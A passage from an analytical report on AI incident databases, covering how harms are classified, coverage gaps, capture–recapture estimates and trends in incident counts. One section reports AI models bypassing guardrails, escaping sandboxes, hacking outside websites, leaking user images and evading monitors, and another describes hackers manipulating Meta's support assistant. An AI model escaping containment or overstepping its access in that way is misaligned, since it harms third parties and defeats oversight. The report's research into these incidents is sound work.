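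1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domain scheme mixes kinds of harm, such as "environmental harm," with causes that can lead to any kind of harm, such as "lack of capability or robustness."

AIM has nine harm types: physical injury, death, psychological, reputational, economic or property, human or fundamental rights, public interest, environmental, and other. It also has a severity field, which does not always match the OECD's own definitions. OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), an AIM entry, has the harm types "Physical (death)" and "Psychological" but the severity "AI incident". Under Perset and Aranda's definitions, an incident that led to a death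 is a serious incident. The label may be lower because the parents' claim was still an allegation, but a search of this field for serious incidents would miss the case.

AIAAIC's curators separate external harms, which fall on individuals, society or the environment, from internal harms, which seem to fall on the organisation responsible. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists four internal kinds: strategic or reputational, operational, financial, and legal or regulatory. AIAAIC's founder, Charlie Pownall, also worked on the separate taxonomy in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024).

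The schemes also differ greatly in how many incidents have labels:

| Scheme | Who or what assigns the labels | How much has labels |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Two human annotators per incident, then peer review | At most 268 AIID incidents |
| GMF | Human annotators | 188 AIID incidents at the time of a 2024 review |
| MIT | A language model | 1,366 AIID incidents in March 2026 |
| AIM | A language model | Entries since November 2024; the OECD is relabelling older ones |
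| AIAAIC | Human curators | Unclear, because only premium members could see the harm labels |

If every incident CSET's analysts annotated has at least one of the 268 sector labels in AIID's charts, they annotated at most 268 incidents, less than a fifth of the 1,460 AIID held in spring 2026. Sidhu and colleagues write that no scheme covers all of AIID, but MIT's comes closest, since its tracker held as many incidents as AIID did in March 2026.

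A software tool made that coverage possible. Simon Mylius explains in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the tool sends two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. The model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and assigns the MIT categories in response to one request, and rates each harm's severity in response to the other.

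### One incident under five schemes

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die while he was using it for homework about the challenges facing older adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini also called him a burden on society, and his sister was next to him at the time.

*Incident 845* in the AI Incident Database has only MIT labels, which software assigned. The psychological label below comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who coded the incident using AIM's list of harm types. The entries marked "inferred" come from applying each scheme's published descriptions.

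| Scheme | Classification |
|---|---|
| CSET | Intangible harm that occurred (inferred) |
| GMF | Goal: conversation; method: language model; cause of failure: unknown, so "potential" at best (inferred) |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT domain | Discrimination and toxicity: exposure to toxic content |
| AIM harm types | Psychological |
| AIAAIC | External harm to an individual; possibly internal reputational harm to Google (inferred) |

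These labels are compatible, but each leaves out most of what happened. The MIT domain label describes the message, not its effect, so it would be the same if the student had laughed. The psychological label depends on his reaction, and Allmendinger and colleagues use his statement that the message scared him "for more than a day" as their evidence of harm. Neither label shows that a chatbot told someone to die. MIT's toxic-content category also covers sexual and hateful material, so a researcher studying suicide would have to read everything in it.

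The cause is the hardest part to classify. Google says Gemini has safety filters, but they did not block the message. Without access to Google's logs and tests, a GMF annotator could only guess whether the main problem lay in the training data, the later safety training or the filters.

### Building a crosswalk

A crosswalk should record both which categories to pair and how well they match. In this small example, each link describes AIM's category relative to the starting category. "Broader" means that AIM's category includes everything in the starting category and more. "Narrower" means the reverse, "partial" means that each category includes incidents the other leaves out, and "absent" means that AIM has no equivalent.

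| Starting category | AIM harm type | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC: environmental | Environmental | Exact | Both cover damage to the environment |
| MIT: compromise of privacy | Human or fundamental rights | Broader | AIM's type also covers discrimination |
| MIT: environmental harm | Environmental | Broader | AIM's type would also cover a chemical spill by a faulty robot, which MIT coders could put under lack of robustness |
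| AIAAIC: individual | Psychological | Narrower | Individuals can also suffer physical injuries |
| MIT: exposure to toxic content | Psychological | Partial | Toxic content can contribute to a death, and distress has other causes |
| MIT: AI welfare and rights | None | Absent | Only "Other" is available |

The one exact link is based on the names of the categories, and even categories that matched perfectly could contain different incidents. AIAAIC has an entry about smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application caused the smog. If the editors of another database agreed and excluded such incidents, its environmental category could have the same definition as AIAAIC's but contain fewer incidents.

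Following one link after another can also produce the wrong category. MIT's privacy category links to AIM's broader human-rights type, which links back to several narrower MIT categories, including unfair discrimination. Someone who followed both links could reclassify a leak of medical records as discrimination.

Suppose AIM labels 100 incidents as psychological harm, and under MIT's scheme 40 of them are toxic content, 35 are targeted manipulation, such as sexual deepfakes of a particular person, and 25 are unsafe reliance on a chatbot. If a researcher has only the AIM labels and must give all 100 incidents the same MIT label, the best choice is toxic content, which is wrong for 60 of them. The toxic-content count would rise from 40 to 100, and the counts for the other two categories would fall to zero.

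The researcher could instead divide the 100 in the proportions 40:35:25. That gives the right totals but does not show which category each incident belongs in. The totals also become wrong when the mix changes. If targeted manipulation grew to 50 of the next 100 incidents, the fixed proportions would still give 35, and the crosswalk would hide an increase that a policymaker might want to see.

AIM also allows several harm types per incident, so its percentages can add up to more than 100%. Allmendinger and colleagues give each incident one MIT subdomain, and AIID's record of the Gemini case also has only one. Translating the entry on the teenager's suicide into a scheme with one label per incident requires choosing between the death and the psychological harm.

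Crosswalks also need version numbers, because schemes change. AIID's page on the Gemini incident still lists 23 MIT subdomains, although there are now 24. Finally, a crosswalk should distinguish between a category the scheme lacks and an incident nobody has labelled yet. For most AIID incidents, a blank CSET field means that no analyst has reviewed the incident, and a researcher who read it as "no harm" would greatly undercount harms.

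### When two fields have the same name

Agarwal and Nene's comparison of AIID and AIAAIC marks "application deployer" as present in both. That isn't enough to enter it in a crosswalk as an exact match, because databases can fill in fields with the same name by different rules.

In April 2026, hackers began taking over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Their targets included the former Obama White House account and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. They put pro-Iranian messages on some accounts and offered others for sale.

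AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, because they follow the EU's AI Act, which defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system "under its authority". The hackers had no authority over Meta's assistant. AIID appears to use the term for people who exploit a system as well as those who run it.

Both definitions of "deployer" are reasonable, but they produce counts of different things. AIID's field could help identify who uses AI systems against other people, while the AI Act's definition is better for identifying which organisations had a duty to control a system. A regulator who treated AIID's deployers as the organisations the law covers would include criminals who had no legal duties as deployers.

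The deployer field is also a problem in the Gemini case. AIID lists "Gemini", which is the product. Allmendinger and colleagues list no deployer because the AI Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal activities.

"Purpose" is another unreliable field. Allmendinger and colleagues told their coders not to copy it from the databases, because in misuse cases it often gives the misuser's aim. For a voice-cloning scam, one coder could reasonably enter "fraud" and another "producing audiobooks".

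"Severity" has the same problem. AIM's entry on the suicide lists its severity as "AI incident", one of the OECD's tiers, whereas Mylius's tool rates how bad each kind of harm was.

Allmendinger and colleagues avoided most of these problems by working from the incident records and news articles instead of copying the databases' labels. Mylius also recommends reclassifying incidents to combine previously incompatible datasets. Reclassification seems better than a crosswalk wherever the articles are still available, because coders can recover details that the old labels left out. It works only if coders apply the new labels consistently.

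### How far coders agree

Two coders can agree often just because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each call 80 of 100 harms intangible and 20 tangible. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 harms, κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

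Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 label a fixed 10% sample independently. Across three runs, agreement between the two models was as follows:

| Label | κ |
|---|---|
| Provider of the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Risk type (MIT's 24 subdomains) | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm (individual, group, organisation, society or nature) | 0.76–0.83 |
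| Where the harm arose (system's own behaviour, people's use of it, or wider society) | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer of the system | 0.66–0.84 |

These are good results, particularly for risk type, where the coders had 24 choices. Deployer has the lowest value and the widest range, so the concept seems difficult even for coders who share a definition. Between Opus and the human coder, κ was 0.92 across all the labels. Agreement on any one label could be weaker, though, and the researchers give no separate κ for AIM's harm types.

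Agreement between the two models does not prove that the labels are right, because both come from Anthropic and may make some of the same mistakes. They also followed the same detailed rules for close calls, and another team could reasonably write different ones. Under these rules, a single fake political video counts as false or misleading information if nobody knows who made it. If a reporter traces it to a political group, the incident moves to disinformation, which is in a different MIT domain, even though the video and the damage it did have not changed.

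### How fine the categories should be

The number of categories can change a study's findings even when the data stay the same. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings, then repeated the comparison with broader categories. They focused particularly on "social system harms", meaning damage to the information environment, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In the table, "never disclosed" means not disclosed before the incident or in the next filing.

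| Categories used for matching | All incidents never disclosed | System failures never disclosed | Social system harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Merging 24 categories into seven reduced the share of social system harms counted as undisclosed from 98% to 58%. About 67 of the 169 such incidents changed from undisclosed to disclosed, although the companies' disclosures were the same. With seven categories, a company that warned investors about inaccurate chatbot answers was also counted as disclosing damage to the whole information environment, because both belong to MIT's misinformation domain.

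The figure for system failures stayed at 33%. Merging can greatly change one group's figure and leave another's unchanged, so no single correction factor can convert results between the two levels of detail.

Finer categories aren't always better. Allmendinger and colleagues considered using the 1,725 risks from which the MIT repository was built, but decided they were too specific. Before an incident, a company can warn only of the general kind of harm, so hardly any warnings would match. But 24 categories are too coarse in places. When two coders checked 94 incidents that the study had counted as disclosed, each found five where the company had warned of a different harm. In one, Tesla's factory robots performed poorly while its warnings concerned its cars, but both counted as lack of robustness.

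It is probably best to store detailed labels and merge them as needed, because merging 24 categories into seven is quick, while splitting them again requires rereading the articles.

### Harms to workers

Some questions do not fit the available categories at any level of detail. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tried to find out how AI affects workers by searching AIM and AIID.

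AIM had a filter for affected stakeholders that included "workers". For the United States between January 2023 and the start of August 2024, that option returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched their news reports for seven terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", and read the results. The searches matched about 126 incidents, of which 57 were about harms or risks to workers.

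AIM's 600 entries should not be read as ten times as many harms to workers as the AIID set contains, because the two counts used different inclusion rules. Of the AIM entries, 35% were about future threats, compared with 25% for AIM as a whole. AIM's label also covered people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure at work. Ledford excluded speculation from the AIID set, along with disputes over hiring and firing inside AI companies. The AIID search was broader in place and time, covering every country and year.

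Keywords can be a poor substitute for a proper label. "Scheduling" matched no irrelevant incidents, but it matched only six of the 57 about workers. "Workplace" matched the most, 22 of the 57, but also matched 15 irrelevant ones. Only 11 of the 33 incidents that matched "compensation" were relevant, partly because the word also appears in stories about settlements with consumers.

Searching by MIT category would miss some cases of harm to workers. The subdomain for inequality and job quality covers job losses and the surveillance of workers, but Allmendinger and colleagues classify the incident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent as a lack of robustness. A count of the job-quality subdomain would therefore leave out the workers who went to hospital. Because "harm to workers" describes who was harmed, the best way to find such cases is a separate field for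 the people affected. AIID names the harmed parties but doesn't sort them into groups such as workers or children.

Ledford concludes that neither database shows the risks to workers reliably enough, or in enough detail, to support policy. That seems fair for the databases as they were in August 2024. The OECD has since replaced AIM's method, but a better classifier would not solve the problem if "workers" still included both the people AI replaces and the people who build it.

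### One scheme or several

Agarwal and Nene propose one set of fields for all databases, covering eight types of harm, severity, causes and the version of the AI application. A shared scheme would let people add up incidents from different databases without a crosswalk. The OECD has moved in this direction with its common reporting framework, for which it reduced 88 possible criteria to 29. Seven of these are mandatory, including the type of harm, its severity and how the AI system was connected to it.

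Sidhu and colleagues argue that category schemes may usefully differ but that definitions should converge. If countries define "incident" differently, a company may have to report an event in one place and not in another. Category schemes can differ without this conflict, because one can describe an incident's cause and another its harm. The OECD itself uses more than one scheme, and the 14 themes in its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* cut across AIM's nine harm types.

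This argument is mostly convincing. An engineer who wants to prevent crashes and an official who wants to compensate victims need different categories, and one scheme for both would be either huge or vague. Schemes also become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on technical methods from before transformers, the design behind today's language models. If every database had adopted that scheme, all would have had to revise it, and their older figures would no longer be comparable with newer ones.

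The distinction between definitions and categories is less clear in law, where an incident's category can determine what a company must do. Under the EU's AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days for one that involves a death, and 15 days for most others. Regulators therefore need to agree on the category as much as on the definition.

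Several schemes also help only if people apply them. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets conditions for adding a new scheme: it should not substantially duplicate an existing one, its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and ideally its categories should map to those of other major schemes. The editors also prefer schemes whose creators have already applied them to all relevant incidents, and organisations that will keep labelling new ones.

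Those last two preferences probably matter more than the mapping. Even a careful mapping loses information, as the crosswalk shows. If two schemes covered the same incidents, a researcher could look up both labels for each incident and wouldn't need a mapping. That is currently impossible for most of AIID, because CSET's and GMF's labels cover only a small part of it. Language models have made it much easier to fill such gaps, at least for harms that news articles describe, but not for technical causes that only the company knows.

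## What the databases miss

Editors can only count, match and label the incidents they hear about. Many AI harms never reach a database, and the ones that do are unrepresentative.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope.

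In one case, an American chatbot produces a shocking reply that goes viral, and the company issues a statement. In another, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes, and the lender replaces it without anyone having noticed the pattern. The table shows how each case might fare in the databases. Most of the reasons in the table are inferred.

| Filter | Viral chatbot reply | Postcode credit model |
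|---|---|---|
| Detection | The user reads it immediately | Each applicant sees only a refusal; the pattern appears only across many applicants |
| Attribution to AI | Obvious | Applicants may blame their income or a bank employee |
| Recording | A screenshot | The lender may never compare postcodes, and may delete the scores along with the old model |
| Disclosure | The user posts it online | The lender has no reason to publish it, and no applicant can afford to sue |
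| Capture | AIM's software and AIID's contributors both see the news stories | A story in a local newspaper might reach neither |
| Scope | An incident for AIID only if it hurt someone or nearly did | AIID's editors could treat a statistical disparity with no identifiable events as an issue |

Scope is the only filter that editors apply on purpose, and the one the viral reply is most likely to fail. The credit model does more harm, but it will probably never reach an editor.

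Small disadvantages at each filter add up quickly. An event with a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 53% chance of reaching the database. If the chance at each filter is 50%, only 1.6% of such events reach it.

An incident record can lack important details even when everyone knows that something went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes are not good enough for understanding incidents that involve AI agents. Investigators need details such as the user's prompts, which a news story may not include.

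AIID has few records that resemble the credit model. It added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and Atherton puts five of them (3%) under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, a group that includes scoring job applicants and setting rents. Such systems probably cause more than 3% of AI harm, but these figures can't confirm that, because nobody knows the real share.

Even a subject that journalists cover heavily can be mostly missing from the databases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm and found 12 records from 2025. They also estimated how many conversations that year fitted the same description. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to American users of all chatbots, multiplied by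 the estimated share of poor responses, and got about four million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

That estimate is rough, and AIID was never meant to list individual conversations. Most of the four million presumably did not end in injury. Still, a reader who saw only the 12 records could not tell how common the behaviour was.

### How the news selects incidents

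Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents in AIID as of March 2025. They warn that journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news, and that almost all the reports are in English. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. Part of that share may reflect how many users these companies have, but a mistake by Google is also more newsworthy than the same mistake by a small firm.

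AIID also depends on a small group of people. Its 123 named contributors account for 84% of all submissions, an average of about 40 each. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent a single report, while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. One prolific submitter told them that the search for reports on an incident ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting or when time ran out.

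The interests of a few editors can affect which topics seem prominent in the database. Seven of the incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that police technology may be prominent because of sampling bias, since a small team of editors submitted many of those reports.

AIM's software finds incidents without contributors' submissions, but it still depends on journalists to report them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that AIID, AIAAIC and AIM all rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report. None of the 1,331 records contains a child's own account, because each came through a journalist,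 litigant, regulator or platform.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check AIID against another source, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 75 AIID incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 to sort the period into phases, such as rare or rapidly expanding, and compared the result with the California reports. The abstract gives a κ of 0.062 for agreement between the two, which is barely better than chance.

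This was a demanding test, since AIID had no incidents in 57% of the months. But journalists write a lot about self-driving cars, so AIID is unlikely to do much better on subjects they cover less.

### What companies report

Companies could fill some of the gaps, but they seldom report incidents in their securities filings. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, the companies reported 33, or 1.7%.

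This figure covers only what companies disclosed in their securities filings. American securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company could leave an incident out of its filings and still admit it in a blog post. All 1,901 incidents were also already in a database, so the figure does not cover incidents known only to the company, which are the most important ones to add.

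Better filings would also not cover most incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the merged data involve no company registered with the American regulator. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues class as malicious use, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer, so there is no known company to ask.

Since 2023, AIID's editors have tried to collect companies' own accounts by tagging reports that contain an official response from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with this tag and found that 97% did not meet AIID's definition of a response. Most recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other outsiders, or quotations that journalists had obtained. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its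 release.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

One news report suggests that the databases miss almost all incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacked websites, set up message boards or tried to get around monitors.

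Most of these episodes would not be incidents in AIID. Some were failed attempts, and some occurred in tests, including tests in which staff deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. According to Mills, most episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Under AIID's current guide, failures confined to testing are presumed to be out of scope. More of the episodes could be hazards under the OECD's definitions, but AIM would record only those that reached the news.

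The total is also less surprising given how many tests the companies run. Mills reports that they carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more, and 5% of 400,000 runs would be 20,000 episodes. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but it could not solve those tasks without escaping.

A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. Anthropic reviewed over 140,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment and hacked real organisations, according to the newsletter SmarterX. Companies can also overlook such cases in their own systems. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI misbehaviour, notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents and that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases.

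If there were 30,000 episodes and only 1% qualified as incidents, that would still be 300, about twice as many as AIID added in three months. Some episodes certainly had effects outside the laboratory. Mills mentions that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found traces of the agents on more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July.

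The Axios figure is good evidence that companies hold a lot of information the databases lack, but it doesn't reliably show how many incidents are missing, because nobody has published the list or checked which entries meet any database's inclusion rules.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

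For incidents, let A and B be the numbers of incidents in two databases, M the number that appear in both, and N the unknown total. The first database contains a share A/N of all incidents. If the databases select incidents independently, the first should contain the same share of the second database's incidents, which is M/B. Setting these equal gives:

A/N = M/B, so N = (A × B) / M

Suppose one database has 1,000 incidents, another has 800, and 200 appear in both. The first database contains a quarter of the second's incidents, so it probably contains a quarter of all incidents, and the total would be 4,000. Together the databases hold 1,600 different incidents (1,000 + 800 − 200), which would leave 2,400 that neither recorded.

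The estimate is very sensitive to M. If the matching software misses 50 of the 200 real matches, M falls to 150 and N rises to 5,333. The number of incidents absent from both databases then seems to be 3,683, over 50% more than before.

A standard 95% interval allows for chance but not for faulty matching. For the original lists, it runs from about 3,560 to 4,410, and 5,333 is far outside it.

### Which way the estimate would be wrong

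AIID, AIAAIC and AIM don't select incidents independently, because they draw on much of the same news and are all more likely to include famous cases. When AI agents broke out of security tests in summer 2026, AIM recorded it in *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (OECD, 2026). AIID covered related events in Incident 1633, whose four reports include a Reuters story. The two databases would probably agree less well on an obscure case.

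Suppose there are 4,000 incidents, 1,000 of them famous, and each of two databases records 70% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones.

| | Real incidents | In each database | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1,000 | 700 | 490 | 910 |
| Obscure | 3,000 | 300 | 30 | 570 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,000 | 520 | 1,480 |

The formula gives 1,000 × 1,000 / 520, or about 1,923 incidents, which is less than half the real number. Most of the overlap comes from famous cases, which makes both databases look much more complete than they are.

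The bias is greatest when one list copies another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a merged collection of aviation accident records, dropped a planned capture–recapture estimate because the collection had already absorbed the two lists meant for comparison. The overlap would have shown only how well the researchers' software read the files. Comparing AIID with the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which reuses AIID's records, would be just as pointless, because the formula would return AIID's own total and suggest that nothing was missing.

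Missed matches push the estimate up, as the example above shows, and so do different inclusion rules. Suppose that 400 of the first database's 1,000 entries are hazards that the second database's rules exclude. These entries can't match anything, so they increase A without increasing M. Without them, the estimate would be 600 × 800 / 200, or 2,400 instead of 4,000. Duplicates within a database have a similar effect.

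These errors could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to. The downward bias seems harder to fix, because researchers can remove hazards and check matches by hand but can't make two databases use different news sources. The method also can't count incidents that have no chance of entering either list, such as the postcode credit model, however carefully someone measures the overlap.

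No one seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite work on the method but don't use it, and the overlap among the three main databases is unpublished. Their self-harm search shows why such an estimate might mean little. If all four individual cases from AIM were also among AIID's eight, the formula would give a total of eight, and if only one were, it would give 32. Either total might be a fair guess at the number of cases that could make the news, but it would not account for the four million conversations.

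The closest application is to the logs of AI agents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) compares several incomplete logs of the same agents to estimate how many actions none of them contained. Theodoro knew the real number and could check the estimates against it. With exact identifiers for each action, the 95% intervals contained the real number about 95% of the time in two test environments. When the software matched records by what the action did, that rate fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other. Anyone comparing AI incident databases has to match records in a similar way, by their descriptions.

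Theodoro also simulated logs that were somewhat more likely to lose actions that another log could not record. When such losses rose by a fifth, only 19% of the intervals contained the true number, even though the intervals were hardly any wider. Obscure incidents create a similar problem because those AIID misses are probably also harder for AIM to find.

### Whether merging the databases widens coverage

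About two-thirds of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' merged data came only from AIM. Even if some of these are undetected duplicates, a researcher who used only the two curated databases would miss many incidents.

But the additional incidents still come from the news. In the invented example, merging raises coverage of famous incidents from 70% to 91%, and of obscure ones from 10% to 19%, so most obscure incidents are still missing. Combining more news-based databases can't add harms that no journalist reported.

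Adding a different kind of source can help more than adding another of the same kind. In Theodoro's main experiment, two logs of the messages between programs gave an interval that contained the real number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a record of what the actions had changed by the end of each run, the interval contained the real number in 269.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled a small list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from its own tests and companies' technical documents, plus two cases that companies shared anonymously. Such a list can include events that no journalist covered.

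Relying on companies' disclosures also introduces bias. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's models may misbehave more often, or Anthropic may publish more detail. A database built from such disclosures would make the most open companies look the worst, and it would still omit a lender that never checked whether its refusals varied by postcode.

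## What a rising count shows

The best-known claims about trends in AI harm rely on AIID or AIM, and most are claims that incidents are rising. The counts have gone up, but it is harder to tell whether AI has become more harmful, because a count can also rise when more people use AI, journalists write about it more, or a database's methods change.

### The published claims

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contains probably the most widely quoted figure. Using AIID's data, it reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly count was under 100 until 2022. The report also charts AIM's monthly incidents, excluding hazards. The monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. The report concludes that both databases show a sharp increase in "reported AI incidents".

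People who cite counts of reported incidents sometimes drop the word "reported" or read too much into the numbers. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing AI for people of different ages, cites the AI Index's figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 (149, 233 and 362) under a heading about the "acceleration" of harm. The count grew by 56% and then by 55%, so its percentage growth did not accelerate. The paper also takes the rise as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe. That may be true, but a count of incidents can't show it, because it measures neither deployment nor safety work.

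Abraham and colleagues describe how quickly a claim can gain authority. In early 2026, a post on AIID's blog said that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline said that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

AIM's data also reach policymakers through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 30 countries back. According to *Safety Is Falling Behind Frontier AI Capabilities*, an article by the consultancy Disaster Avoidance Experts, the report uses AIM to show a sustained rise in incidents involving AI-generated content. The consultancy tells executives that the rise means more impersonation, fraud and harassment, but it could also mean more news coverage of them.

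In late November 2026, the OECD wrote on AIM's front page that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had "gone down as a share of all AI news". Using a share helps correct for the growth of AI journalism, but a falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer. More stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it, even if AI caused just as much harm as before.

Shares can also mislead when they compare types of harm. The OECD's paper on 14 media themes finds that some are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it, and others come and go. If a theme grew from 20 of 100 reports to 30 of 200, its share would fall from 20% to 15%, even though it had 50% more reports.

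Trends also differ between types of harm, which a single total hides. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022.

| Claim | Database | Does another source agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 (AI Index) | AIID | AIM also rises, but changed its method in November 2024 |
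| Monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026 (AI Index) | AIM | AIID's yearly count also rises, but the AI Index's figures stop at 2025 |
| Incidents involving AI-generated content keep climbing (Safety Report, as the consultancy describes it) | AIM | AIID's deepfake incidents surged in 2023 |
| Incidents have fallen as a share of AI news (OECD) | AIM | No comparable figure from AIID |

Agreement between AIID and AIM is fairly weak confirmation, because both depend on much of the same news. A better check is a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, which asked business leaders about incidents at their own organisations, using the OECD's definition. The share reporting any incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while AIID's count rose by 55%. But among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey therefore suggests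 more incidents at about the same proportion of organisations. It leaves out China, and the rise from 30% to 50% is less certain than the steady 8%, because it is based on only the respondents who reported incidents.

### Four reasons a count can rise

Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often someone records the harm. Duplicate records add a fourth:

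records = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being recorded × records per incident

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which the harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. In this invented example, a chatbot becomes twice as safe per conversation, yet the database shows almost four times as many records:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
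| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Probability of being recorded | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Records per recorded harm | 1.2 | 1.5 | × 1.25 |
| Records in the database | 12 | 45 | × 3.75 |

The number of harms also rises in this example, from 200 to 300. A company could truthfully say that its chatbot had become safer even as a hospital treated more victims. People who argue about whether AI harm is "rising" are sometimes talking about different quantities, the rate of harm and the total number of harms.

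The formula is valid only if every record describes a real incident. Composite stories and false allegations add records without adding harms, so an analyst should remove those records before applying the formula.

If recording habits stayed the same, the AI Index's 55% rise means more harm per use only if use grew by less than 55%. Chatbot use almost certainly grew by more than that. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected. Companies are using more AI too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) cites EU statistics showing that the share of firms using AI rose across industries between 2023 and 2025, and multiplied in some traditional ones, such as manufacturing and construction.

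Nobody can divide AIID's total by a single measure of exposure, because the total includes car crashes, wrongful arrests and voice scams, and there is no sensible way to add miles, face searches and phone calls. An exposure estimate has to cover a much narrower category of incident.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues propose a format called SORT for such questions. It specifies a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. They modelled it on a format that doctors use to frame questions about treatments.

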